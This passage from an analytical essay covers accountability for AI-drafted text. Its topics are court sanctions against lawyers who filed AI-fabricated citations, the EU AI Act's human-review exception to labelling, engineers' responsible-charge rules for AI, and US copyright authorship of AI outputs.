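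Elrod's court listed 21 errors in Hersh's brief. Sixteen were fabricated quotations, 15 of them attributed to court decisions and one to the opposing side's brief. The other five misrepresented the law or the facts. In one, Hersh cited a decision as reversing a penalty when it had upheld one. In another, she claimed that the other side had never served a formal motion for Rule 11 penalties, though it had.

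When the court asked for an explanation, Hersh wrote that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges searched the databases she named and could not find the quotations. When asked directly, she admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges did not believe that was all she had used it for. They fined her $2,500 and wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if she had been forthcoming. They had already cancelled the $33,000 penalty for reasons unrelated to AI.

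The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered a rule requiring anyone filing a document to certify either that no generative AI had helped prepare it or that a human had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners sent comments, and many argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead. In 2026, Elrod still considered the existing rules sufficient, although she conceded that the problem was getting worse.

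The facts of *LNU* suggest another reason to be wary of the proposed wording. Sethi said he believed his firm's ban had kept AI out of the brief. He could have sincerely certified that nobody had used it, and the certificate would then have required no check. Lawyers may also find it hard to say what counts as using AI. The legal journalist Joe Patrice argues in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that so much legal software now includes AI that diligent lawyers would have to put the label on everything.

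A certificate about the citations avoids both problems. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions one state's recent court rule requiring filings to include a verification that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". Strictly, this adds little to what a signature already means, but it may still help by reminding the lawyer to check the citations before filing.

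### Five names on one brief

In *Lexos*, a patent case, five lawyers put their names to two briefs with invented or misused authorities. Sandeep Seth, a patent lawyer with 30 years' experience, had used ChatGPT to find supporting cases. In one prompt, he asked it to write, as a judge, an order rejecting the other side's motion. ChatGPT gave him strong quotations, several of them made up, and he told none of his colleagues where they came from.

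Robinson publicly admonished all five lawyers and set the other penalties according to what each had done.

| Lawyer | Part in the briefs | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Seth, co-counsel | Added ChatGPT's citations without checking them | $5,000, loss of permission to appear in the case, and a duty to report himself to his licensing bodies |
| Joe, lead counsel | Read neither brief | $3,000 and an order to set up checking procedures at his firm |
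| Kula, senior counsel | Read neither brief | $3,000 |
| Cooper, local counsel | Read both but did not check the citations | $1,000 |
| Doell, junior lawyer | Drafted other sections and made small edits | None |

The court included all of them because a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to make her own reasonable inquiry before signing. She may let someone else do the research, but under the District of Kansas ruling, blindly relying on a colleague does not count as an inquiry. Robinson added that Joe and Kula could have avoided the risk simply by not signing.

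Many people would say Cooper reviewed the drafts. He received them on the day they were due, read them from beginning to end and understood the arguments, but he didn't know where the cited authorities came from. None of the citations stood out to him. He had noticed and corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier brief, but invented citations usually have no such visible flaw.

Having five lawyers check the same citations is less wasteful than it may seem, because any lawyer can look up a case and not everyone on a team has to sign. Hardwig's physicists, by contrast, could reasonably rely on a colleague's calibration, since verifying it may take years of specialist training.

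The weakest part of the ruling concerns Michael Doell, the junior lawyer. His superiors had not asked or expected him to question the work of someone with decades more experience, and Robinson called his position "untenable". She still found that he had broken Rule 11, but imposed no further penalty. This follows Duff's distinction, since Doell had to answer for the brief but deserved little blame. However, a public admonishment can still hurt a young lawyer's career, and the advice not to sign was much easier for Joe to follow than for Doell.

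Joe's firm, like Sethi's, had banned AI. Robinson wanted training and verification instead, partly because a firm's ban does not bind outside lawyers such as Seth. Seth promised never again to use AI to find cases. Robinson responded similarly to that promise, because his fault was using a tool he didn't understand and failing to check what it gave him.

The English High Court took a similar view in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), holding that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when somebody else did the research. The ruling covered two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist, and in the other, a solicitor had filed research that his own client had done with AI. The court referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators and warned that the worst conduct could amount to contempt of court, which can carry a prison sentence.

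### Who else should have noticed?

The government's lawyers responded to Sethi's opening brief without mentioning that two of the cases it cited did not exist. The Ninth Circuit judges noted this in one sentence and did not criticise the lawyers. None of the three American rulings recognises a duty to the court to catch an opponent's false citations. Rule 11 makes lawyers responsible for the papers they present, and a lawyer does not vouch for an opponent's brief by replying to it.

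The opposing lawyer does owe her own client competent work, however, and she can hardly answer a precedent without looking it up. Overstock's lawyers looked up the citations in *Lexos* and gave the court a table of the errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined the lawyer who had filed fabricated quotations but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side had not alerted the court.

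Relying on opponents to find errors also assumes that they have read the cases themselves. Amir (2026) reported in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used AI.

Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* describes how two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, also failed to verify AI output and issued error-filled rulings in 2025. Both withdrew their rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out the problems. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that in each case a staff member had used an AI tool and the draft had gone out before the usual review.

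Something similar happened at Sethi's firm, where a junior person wrote the draft and a senior person's name went on it. But Rule 11 applies only to lawyers and people who represent themselves, so nobody could fine Wingate or Neals under it. The parties had a stronger complaint than if a lawyer's brief had misled the judge with a false citation, because a court order binds people until someone withdraws or overturns it.

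### Penalties for the error and for the cover-up

Several of the heaviest penalties were for what lawyers did after someone noticed the errors. The Ninth Circuit judges said they disciplined Sethi and Rounds so severely, including the suspension, because of their repeated lack of candour. If the two had disclosed the AI use in their first correction and apologised, a lighter penalty might have been enough.

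The judges also said that a lawyer who discovers a hallucination in her brief must immediately tell the court and the other side, describe the kind of error and explain how it happened. Sethi again failed to do this in another appeal, where he replaced two invented cases and wrote only that the brief contained errors. He had claimed that those cases were real by signing the original brief, and replacing them without admitting that they were invented did not correct that claim.

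In an Oregon case, KIOS reported, a federal court ordered a lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the court found that deleting the fake cases from the brief but leaving in their statements of law was a cover-up.

*Lexos* is therefore better evidence of the penalty for careless signing alone. Seth admitted his use of ChatGPT within eight days of Overstock's reply, and the fines ranged from $1,000 to $5,000. Even in that case, Robinson fined Joe and Kula more than Cooper partly because they would not accept that they had done wrong. The National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* describes a South Carolina lawyer who filed invented cases, admitted it with remorse and paid nothing, though the judge ordered him to take classes.

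Clients can lose more than their lawyers do. The National Law Review also reports a New York case in which the lawyer kept filing false citations after several warnings, and included some in his explanation of the earlier ones. The court ended the case by entering judgment against his client. In *Lexos*, Robinson struck out the faulty brief and allowed only a version without the offending citations, which left the client with three of its original authorities on that motion.

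### How many cases there are

Most published counts come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin. It covers court decisions worldwide in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It listed 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. Vaquill reports 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. That is about five additions a day, although some may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

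People who represent themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. By Vaquill's count, the entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, with another 361 so far in 2026. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction. Among entries that give a dollar amount, the median is $3,000, but the amounts mix fines with legal fees.

These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers filed AI-drafted briefs without trouble or how many false citations went unnoticed. The rise could reflect more use of AI, worse checking, more suspicious judges or better reporting to Charlotin, who relies partly on contributors. The database also includes warnings and a few decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. It probably undercounts inaccuracies more than fabrications, since a judge has to read the cited case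 to find an inaccuracy.

### Where citations are a special case

A legal citation gives a volume and page number where anyone can find the decision. A judge who suspects a citation is false can check it in minutes, and the signer cannot claim that she was unable to do the same. Few claims in other documents are as easy to check. The official's pipe count is nearly as easy, but her ranking of districts is much harder.

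The facts in a brief can take more work to check than the law, because a lawyer can find a published decision online but has to go through the trial record to catch false testimony. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* concerns police testimony that ChatGPT invented.

The judges in *LNU*, *Fletcher* and *Lexos* also did not need to consider the larger choices in a brief, such as which arguments to make and which to put first. A model might cite every case correctly but lead with a weak argument and leave out a strong one. A signer who never thought about those choices has adopted what Ye calls an unowned judgment, and the client may lose because of it. The duty of competence applies in principle, and the Ninth Circuit judges wrote that a lawyer must "read and reason". But an omitted argument leaves no false statement for a judge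 to find, so these rulings give little guidance on how a court would establish that a signer had failed to reason.

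## How much review must come before a person vouches?

Courts usually decide whether a lawyer reviewed a brief carefully enough after somebody has found a mistake in it. Two other sets of rules set the required level of review in advance. European Union law exempts AI-generated text from a labelling rule if a competent person has examined the finished draft and somebody takes responsibility for publishing it. American engineering rules generally require more, because an engineer who certifies a design must also have directed the work while it was under way.

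### The EU's labelling rule and its exception

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to write or alter a text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

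The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give "public interest" a broad meaning that includes public health, public services and the environment. If the water department were in the EU, the rule would cover its lead briefing. The rule would also cover an AI-written storm warning on a weather institute's social media page, but not a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. The duty to label would fall on the department, because the Commission does not count employees who follow an employer's instructions as separate users of the system.

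Authorities can fine an offender up to €15 million, or a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### What the Commission counts as review

The Commission describes human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or similar body can in practice approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, such as whether its sources are trustworthy. Either human review or editorial control is enough for the first half of the exception. A spell-check, an automated review, a quick approval or merely having an editorial policy is not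 enough.

An official who reads the briefing on lead for eight minutes and signs it without opening the pipe register has therefore not reviewed it. If she knows nothing about corrosion chemistry, she also needs a colleague to check the paragraph on orthophosphate. But the Commission doesn't specify how many facts a reviewer must check. A reviewer who checked only the ten most important of a briefing's 30 claims could argue that she had met the minimum.

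The second half of the exception requires a person or organisation to have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The public should be able to easily find out who this is and how to contact them. The responsible party can be a company or a post such as editor-in-chief, so readers may never learn the name of the person who checked the text.

The exception lapses if someone uses AI to make a substantive change after sign-off. Suppose the official approves the briefing, and a colleague then asks the model to cut it to 300 words for the website. The short version needs a label or a fresh review even if the model only left things out, because one of them may be the warning that boiling doesn't remove lead.

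The Commission gives examples of texts that do and do not qualify for the exception:

| Text | What happened before publication | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article altered by AI, or an AI summary of one | The editor-in-chief exercised editorial control, and the newspaper's publisher is responsible | No |
| Academic blog altered by AI | Colleagues peer-reviewed it, and their research centre is responsible | No |
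| AI-generated public safety warnings | A public official approved them, and the civil protection agency is responsible | No |
| A listed company's AI-generated sustainability report | Professionals in relevant jobs, such as compliance, reviewed it | No |
| AI-supported translation of an article that a person wrote | A person reviewed the translation | No |
| AI-generated articles about EU policy on a website | Nobody deliberately reviewed them | Yes |
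| AI-generated articles | Another AI system reviewed and edited them, and a human editor checked the grammar | Yes |
| AI-generated, self-published book on climate change | No competent person or organisation reviewed it | Yes |

The safety warnings are the hardest of these to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The only review described in the example is an official's approval, but approval without fact-checking would not meet the Commission's minimum. An official who sends a notice about a burst water main at night, before she can confirm the details, should therefore label it. Labeling it takes her a few seconds and doesn't delay the warning.

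### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts also wrote the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to help organisations follow the rule. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Organisations that don't sign it must show compliance in another way.

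News organisations and other media companies that already work under editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must identify whoever holds editorial responsibility, by name, role and contact details, and describe the staff and procedures allocated to review. Signatories must also publish contact details for that person, post or organisation. They don't have to document the review of any particular text.

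An earlier draft was more demanding. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected that the draft's requirements for procedures and documentation would be difficult to carry out and would raise problems for constitutionally protected freedoms.

The final code contains an error that could matter to publishers that don't review their texts. It defines the texts it covers as those with no human review or editorial control *and* nobody holding editorial responsibility, but the Act requires a label if either is missing. A newspaper that takes responsibility for AI-written articles but never reviews them must therefore label them, even though a literal reading of the code's definition excludes them. The Act prevails where the two conflict.

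The European Commission (2026) lists 219 organisations that had signed the part of the code on labels by 18 November 2026. They include the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors and the Lithuanian news company Delfi.

### Responsible charge and the ban on plan stamping

In the United States, a licensed engineer certifies a plan by signing it and adding her professional seal. She may do this only if she was in responsible charge of the work, which means she had control over it during its development. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers, describes an engineer who is involved "from conception to completion". She makes the engineering decisions herself or supervises the people who make them. If she only reviewed the drawings afterwards, she was not in responsible charge.

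The NSPE code of ethics forbids engineers to sign any plan "not prepared under their direction and control". Sealing such a plan is called plan stamping. A seal shows builders and inspectors that a licensed engineer takes responsibility for the decisions in the plan. If engineers could sell seals to anyone who brought them a finished drawing, licensing would do little to protect the public.

The society's ethics board has dealt with versions of this problem since 1964, as it recounts in *Equipment Design Certification*. In the first case, a state health department put its district engineer's name and seal on every plan, including those his assistant had reviewed in his absence. The board held that the assistant alone should sign those plans, because he had made the decision. In a later case, an engineer sealed a manufacturer's drawings of an alarm system after designing only the part that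 connected it to the building's existing speakers. The board told him to seal his own part and have another engineer seal the rest.

These rules do not require an engineer to draw everything personally. The board was once stricter, but NSPE explains that it changed its view to avoid imposing an "impossible standard", and accepted that an engineer may seal plans that other people prepared if he has checked them. State definitions also vary, and *Equipment Design Certification* mentions that some state boards let engineers seal documents they have "critically examined and evaluated", which sounds much closer to the EU's idea of review.

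North Carolina's rule is among the strictest. It requires "direction throughout the development of the work", and *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) applies this requirement to AI. An engineer may give an AI system only data that a licensed professional has verified. She must oversee all the inputs, supervise both the work in progress and the final product, and be able to reproduce the output without AI. She must also keep detailed records of the inputs and outputs. In *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation for the same board, Evans (2026) reminds engineers that they bear the burden of proving responsible charge. By contrast, a European publisher that follows the code does not have to record individual reviews.

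The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying asks for somewhat less in its statement on AI. It wants engineers to oversee all critical processes, check AI outputs independently and document the methods, data and assumptions behind them, but it does not ask them to be able to redo the work without AI. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent this statement to engineers in Idaho as guidance in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), without adopting it into law.

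### An engineer, a report and a set of plans

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, NSPE's ethics board applied responsible charge to AI. Engineer A, an environmental engineer, had to write a report on a contaminant for a client and prepare plans and specifications for changing the groundwater infrastructure at a site. The report included an analysis of groundwater data from the same site, which the engineer had been observing for over a year. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had just retired.

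Engineer A used AI for both jobs and did not tell the client. For the report, the engineer gave an AI program the client's information and refined the result with a few prompts. The engineer then reviewed it thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, searching the web to make sure the wording didn't match existing text, and adjusting some phrases. Engineer A sealed the report and sent it to the client marked as a draft.

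The plans came from a newly released drafting tool that Engineer A had never used. The engineer gave them only a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked key safety features required by local regulations. The report was satisfactory, but the client remarked that it read as if two different people had written it.

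The board considered three questions:

1. Was it ethical to use AI for the report, given the thorough check?
2. Was it ethical to use AI for the plans, given only a high-level review?
3. Did Engineer A have to tell the client about the AI?

The board held that Engineer A's thorough review had kept the report under the engineer's direction and control, and compared that review to checking an intern's draft. But Engineer A was at fault for two things unrelated to how closely the engineer reviewed the text: putting the client's private information into an open AI program without permission, and leaving out necessary technical citations.

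The board found that using the tool was acceptable in itself, but that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing the plans without maintaining responsible charge over the tool and its output. It wrote that engineers should treat AI much as they would an intern, by setting guidelines and constraints for a solution, challenging the result and making sure they understand it.

The board concluded that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about using AI unless their contract required it, though it encouraged engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the board's own discussion, where it argued that AI had shaped the documents so much that the duty to credit engineering work called for disclosure.

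The two main rulings are also hard to reconcile. The board accepted a review of the report done after AI had drafted it. But it condemned the plans partly by quoting the NSPE definition, under which reviewing documents after they have been prepared is not enough. Engineer A had supplied the information in both cases, so prior involvement doesn't clearly separate them. The obvious difference is that Engineer A checked the report thoroughly but barely checked the plans.

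The plans would also have failed the EU's test, since the Commission rejects cursory approval. The case therefore doesn't settle whether it would have been enough for Engineer A to let the tool produce the plans and then spend a week checking them. The board's advice about setting constraints suggests it would not.

### One flood report under both standards

Suppose an AI system drafts a 40-page flood-safety report for a town with 300 homes behind a river embankment. The report tells residents to leave if the forecast river level is above 6.2 metres, and it recommends raising a low stretch of the embankment. An engineer at the town's flood agency receives the complete draft and has the authority to reject it. She spends two days comparing its measurements with the survey records, corrects three measurements and approves the report. The agency takes responsibility for the report and gives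 its contact details on its website.

Under Article 50(4), the agency can publish this report without a label because the reviewer is competent, she examined the substance and checked the facts, and an identifiable body answers for the result. If the agency then has AI translate the report into Polish, someone who reads Polish must review the translation or the agency must label it.

Responsible charge also depends on who chose the safety margin. The report's evacuation threshold of 6.2 metres is the lowest point on the embankment, 6.8 metres, minus 0.6 metres for waves and settling soil. The engineer can check the 6.8 against the survey, and the subtraction is correct, but the 0.6 is a judgement that isn't in the survey. If she had made that judgement herself at the start, she might have chosen 0.9 metres, which would have lowered the threshold to 5.9. If the forecast were 6.0 metres, 300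 households would be told to leave under her threshold but to stay under the current one.

A careful reviewer might question the 0.6 because it appears in the report, but other decisions may not appear there. The system may have tested the embankment's stability at four places and skipped the one where an old drainage pipe runs through it. She can check every calculation in the report without learning about the pipe.

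To satisfy North Carolina's rule, she would choose the margin, the soil data and the test locations before the system calculated anything. She would look at the results for each stretch before the system used them to recommend repairs, repeat the important calculations without AI, and keep the records. Responsible charge is a form of stepwise supervision in which the steps are engineering decisions, so she wouldn't have to approve the prose word by word. A 15,000-word report may contain 20 such decisions.

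She may still be able to use the finished draft if it arrives before she has done any of this. She could list the decisions it contains, add any it should have included, and make each one again herself, so that the draft becomes one input to her design. A state board that accepts documents an engineer has "critically examined and evaluated" would probably let her seal the result. A stricter board might object that she joined too late, although her work after receiving the draft was arguably part of developing the design.

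The agency could also split the report, so that she directs and seals the technical part while a colleague reviews the advice to residents. North Carolina lets several professionals certify the same work if each notes under the seal which subject they are responsible for. The two parts still have to agree, so someone must check that the evacuation level in the advice matches the one she sealed.

### Why is a finished draft enough for one and not the other?

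The EU rule only determines whether readers get a notice about AI, so it can be met with weaker evidence of care than a rule about what people may build. A publisher whose review falls short of the EU exception can still publish the same text with a label, while an engineer who was not in responsible charge can't properly seal the plans at all.

So an organisation also shouldn't treat the exception as proof that it was careful enough. The people behind the embankment rely on the 6.2 metres as a builder relies on a sealed drawing, and seeing a label doesn't affect whether water comes over the top.

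Mistakes are also easier to find in some kinds of work than in others. A reviewer can check a sentence about a council vote against the council's minutes. A design is harder to check because it depends on choices that the finished drawing may not show, and an error in it can kill someone. News articles contain hidden choices too, such as what to leave out, and Ye's unowned judgments can appear in any text. But readers can compare several articles about the same vote, whereas the residents who depend on an embankment have no second one to compare it with.

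Plan stamping suggests a further reason to require involvement from the start, which is that a seal doesn't show how much review came before it. It looks the same whether the engineer spent a week examining the finished plan or sealed it for a fee in five minutes. Requiring engineers to be involved from the start and to document their work gives a licensing board records to examine. EU officials could ask for similar records of editorial work, but the Scandinavian unions' objection shows why inspecting journalists is more sensitive.

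The engineering standard can be too strict, however. Suppose software compares 10,000 layouts for a town's storm drains and proposes the cheapest one. An engineer couldn't follow the whole search, but she could test the chosen layout against every storm in the town's requirements in an afternoon. North Carolina's guidelines leave unclear whether being "capable of reproducing the output" means repeating the search or recalculating how the chosen layout performs. Requiring the recalculation is reasonable, but requiring the full search would exclude a design that she can check very well.

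Even then, her test checks only the requirements on the list. If nobody wrote down that the hospital's access road must stay dry, a layout that floods it will pass. Early involvement therefore helps an engineer most when she uses it to set the requirements, while watching the software work through 10,000 options adds little.

### Does the exception hide AI use from readers?

Readers of the flood report cannot tell that an AI system drafted it, and critics of the EU rule think they should know. Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated journalism*, used survey data from the Netherlands to compare Article 50 with what news readers want, and argued that it does too little for them. Many people would expect a label most on professional news, yet a panel report by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, predicted that the duty would most likely not apply to editorial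 media content.

The exception is also hard to police. Anyone affected can complain to the authorities, but a reader who doesn't suspect AI has no reason to. If an authority investigates, the publisher may have a review policy and a list of staff but no record that anybody read that particular text. Even the contact details can be hard to find, because the Commission lets publishers put them in a website's terms and conditions. Elsewhere in the same guidelines, it rejects terms of use as a place for AI disclosures because people often don't read them.

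A separate rule, Article 50(2), might help a little, because it requires companies that provide AI systems to mark their output in a form software can detect. It has no exception for text that a person later reviews, so a suspicious reader could run the flood report through a detector. But the mark may not survive careful editing. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argues that tracking a text's origin is not feasible when editors and an AI system revise it repeatedly, at least in the fact-checking systems it examined. The code's drafters also accept that current methods often cannot watermark a text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words).

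The first argument for the exception is that labels give readers little information. According to the European Commission's code, labels concern a text's artificial origin and are not meant to show whether it is trustworthy. If every text written with AI's help had to carry one, the flood report that an engineer checked for two days would have the same label as a report that nobody had read. As more writers use AI, readers would see the label so often that they would probably stop noticing it.

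The exception also gives publishers a reason to check their reports. An agency can publish a report without a label only if a competent person reviews the report and the agency accepts responsibility for it. If the label were required even for reviewed reports, the agency would gain nothing under this rule by paying for two days of an engineer's time. On the commitment account of responsibility, residents are better off with an agency that must defend the 6.2-metre figure than with a notice that AI was involved.

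The EU's rules on pictures fit this reasoning. If the flood report includes a realistic AI-generated photo of the town's main street under water, the agency must label it even after an expert has reviewed it. The expert can correct a false sentence about the river level, but the picture still won't be a photograph of a real event, however much they review it.

The incentive argument works only if publishers expect someone to notice when they skip the review. MJRC (2026), a media research centre, plans to study how European news organisations use the exception during its first year, including the safeguards they say they apply, but these statements won't establish whether an editor opened a particular article.

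The exception would be easier to enforce if each text had a short record of the reviewer's name, the date and what she checked. The unions' worries about press freedom are a serious reason not to require this of newsrooms. They are a much weaker reason not to require it of a flood agency or a listed company, and the code already treats media organisations separately. The engineer who spent two days on the flood report could fill in such a record in a few minutes.

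The Act allows a publisher to go further and tell readers both that AI drafted a text and what a person checked. The agency could print "AI drafted this report, and our engineer checked its measurements against the 2025 survey". Residents would learn where the text came from, who is responsible for it and what she checked. They might also notice that the sentence doesn't say she checked the safety margin.

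## Does choosing among AI outputs make a person the author?

A person can review a text carefully enough to vouch for it without being its author. Authorship under copyright law depends on who determined the words, because the author can stop others from copying them. For a scholarly journal, authorship also depends on who will answer for the claims.

### Why writing the prompt is not enough

In the United States, copyright arises automatically when an author writes down something original, but American owners generally have to register a work with the US Copyright Office before suing anyone for copying it. The Office therefore had to decide what to do with applications for works made with AI. It invited comments, received more than 10,000, and published its position in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025).

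Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself. Anyone may publish a briefing on lead pipes that opens with safety advice, as long as they don't copy somebody else's sentences. The U.S. Copyright Office regards a prompt as instructions that convey ideas. The AI system determines most of the expression, so the person who wrote the prompt is not the author of the result. She may own the copyright in the prompt itself if it is creative enough.

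The Office based this on cases about people who hire others. In one, a charity conceived a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions. An appeals court held that such suggestions were only ideas and did not make the charity a joint author. In another, a man told a printer exactly how to rescale and reprint a collection of maps. The man was the author because the printer only carried out his instructions. If a language model's role were as mechanical as the printer's, its user would be the author too, but the Office thinks today's systems are much more like the sculptor.

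The US Copyright Office tested a detailed prompt in an image generator. The prompt described a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and specified the lighting, fog and "highly detailed wood". The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the wood. The system supplied details the prompt hadn't specified, including the cat's breed and pose and a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

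One prompt on one system is weak evidence, and image generators have improved since. But a system that followed instructions better would only have added the missing wood. It would still have had to choose the breed, because the prompt didn't specify one. Similarly, an official who asks for "a calm 2,000-word briefing with the safety advice first" leaves nearly every sentence to the model.

In the Copyright Office's view, a user doesn't become the author by revising the prompt many times. Each revision gives the user more results to choose from, but no more control over how the system produces them. The user's effort doesn't count either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that copyright rewards originality, not hard work.

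Some copyright scholars disagree. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her original conception should count as its author. The Office accepts that such instructions could make someone an author if future systems give users more control. It adds that future systems could also give users less control, since some already rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it.

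The Office does protect a person's own words or drawings when they remain in the output. It registered *Rose Enigma*, a picture that an AI system made from an artist's hand-drawn mask and flowers, but only for the parts of her drawing that were still visible. By the same reasoning, Kerstin Cable could claim any passages from her handwritten notes that remained in the article ChatGPT made from them.

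### Claiming a text by accepting it

Some commenters argued to the Office that a user becomes the author of an output by reviewing and accepting it. Lawyers call this authorship by adoption. The idea comes from a 1951 case about engravings that copied old paintings. The court said that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, he could adopt the accidental variation as his own and copyright it. The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association similarly compared the user to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until it matches the picture in her head.

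The law professor Daniel Gervais replied with his own example, in which someone goes into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance, and finds one. That person has recognised the picture they wanted but hasn't painted it. Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, who also write on copyright, add that if adopting a finished work were enough to make someone the author, people would in effect own ideas, because their only contribution would be knowing what they wanted.

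The U.S. Copyright Office agreed with the critics that picking a single output "is not itself a creative act". I think the engraver is a poor precedent for AI users in any case. His accident changed a few lines in a plate he was cutting himself, but an official who picks one of eight drafts didn't write any of them.

Photography is a harder case for the Office. A wildlife photographer may leave a camera in a forest without knowing which animal will walk past, yet she owns the copyright in the picture. The Office explains that she chose the location, angle, speed and exposure, and that the test is how much a person controls, not whether she can predict the result. But photographers need very little control. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* points to the Office's manual, which says that if ten members of a camera club photograph the Washington Monument on the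 same afternoon, the Office will register all ten pictures, even if some look remarkably similar.

A tourist can therefore hold the copyright in a snapshot that took a second, while someone who spent weeks on prompts has no copyright in the output. The Copyright Office's position is consistent, because the tourist's framing directly determines what is in the photograph, but it makes copyright a poor guide to how much thought a person put into a work.

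### What selection and arrangement can protect

A person can still get a copyright by creatively selecting and arranging several pieces. *Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic book with text by a human author and pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the text, the choice of pictures and the author's arrangement of words and pictures on each page. It did not register the pictures themselves, so someone else could reuse one of them without infringing her copyright.

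A later registration went further because it involved a single picture. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI-generated works?*, the company Invoke registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* after the Office published its 2025 position. Kent Keirsey generated an image, then edited many parts of it by inpainting, which means marking one area and having the system regenerate only that area. Invoke recorded the whole process on video. The Office accepted that Keirsey had selected, coordinated and arranged the picture's elements.

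As ChatGPT Is Eating the World observes, inpainting also uses prompts. Regenerating an entire picture hundreds of times does not by itself give a person a claim to authorship, but regenerating it one area at a time may, because the person then decides where each element goes. ChatGPT has a comparable tool for text that lets a user highlight a passage and ask for changes to it, and the Office mentions it among the tools that can give users this kind of control. Whether a particular set of edits is creative enough depends on the case.

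Applied to the water department's briefing, the Office's position would probably lead to these results:

| What the official did | What copyright would cover |
|---|---|
| Wrote a detailed prompt and accepted the draft | Nothing in the draft |
| Picked one of eight complete drafts | Nothing in the draft |
| Supplied her own notes, parts of which survive | The surviving parts |
| Rewrote six paragraphs in her own words | Her rewriting |
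| Picked 20 passages from a large collection and put them in order | Her selection and order, but not the passages |

The last row applies only if the person combines enough pieces. The Office generally refuses to register a selection of only two or three elements, so combining the opening of one draft with the ending of another would not qualify.

Applicants must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and briefly describe what the human author contributed. Authors Alliance notes that the Office does not ask for documents to support the description, and that nobody knows what evidence would persuade a court. Authors Alliance also asks how a judge should separate the human parts from the AI parts of a work that looks like a single whole. Invoke's video is one way to prepare for such a dispute.

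### Where the American cases stand

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture he said his AI system had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed that a work needs a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) explains that this leaves the appeals court's ruling in place without endorsing it.

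*Thaler v. Perlmutter* offers little guidance on whether an official who works on a draft is its author. Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter* quotes the question Thaler put to the Supreme Court, which was about works made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". Because Thaler said he had played no part in making the picture, the courts did not have to decide how large a part would have been enough to make him its author.

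*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises that question directly. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* using more than 600 prompts in Midjourney, then touched it up in Photoshop. The image won first place at the Colorado State Fair. When the Copyright Office refused to register it, he sued in the federal trial court in Colorado.

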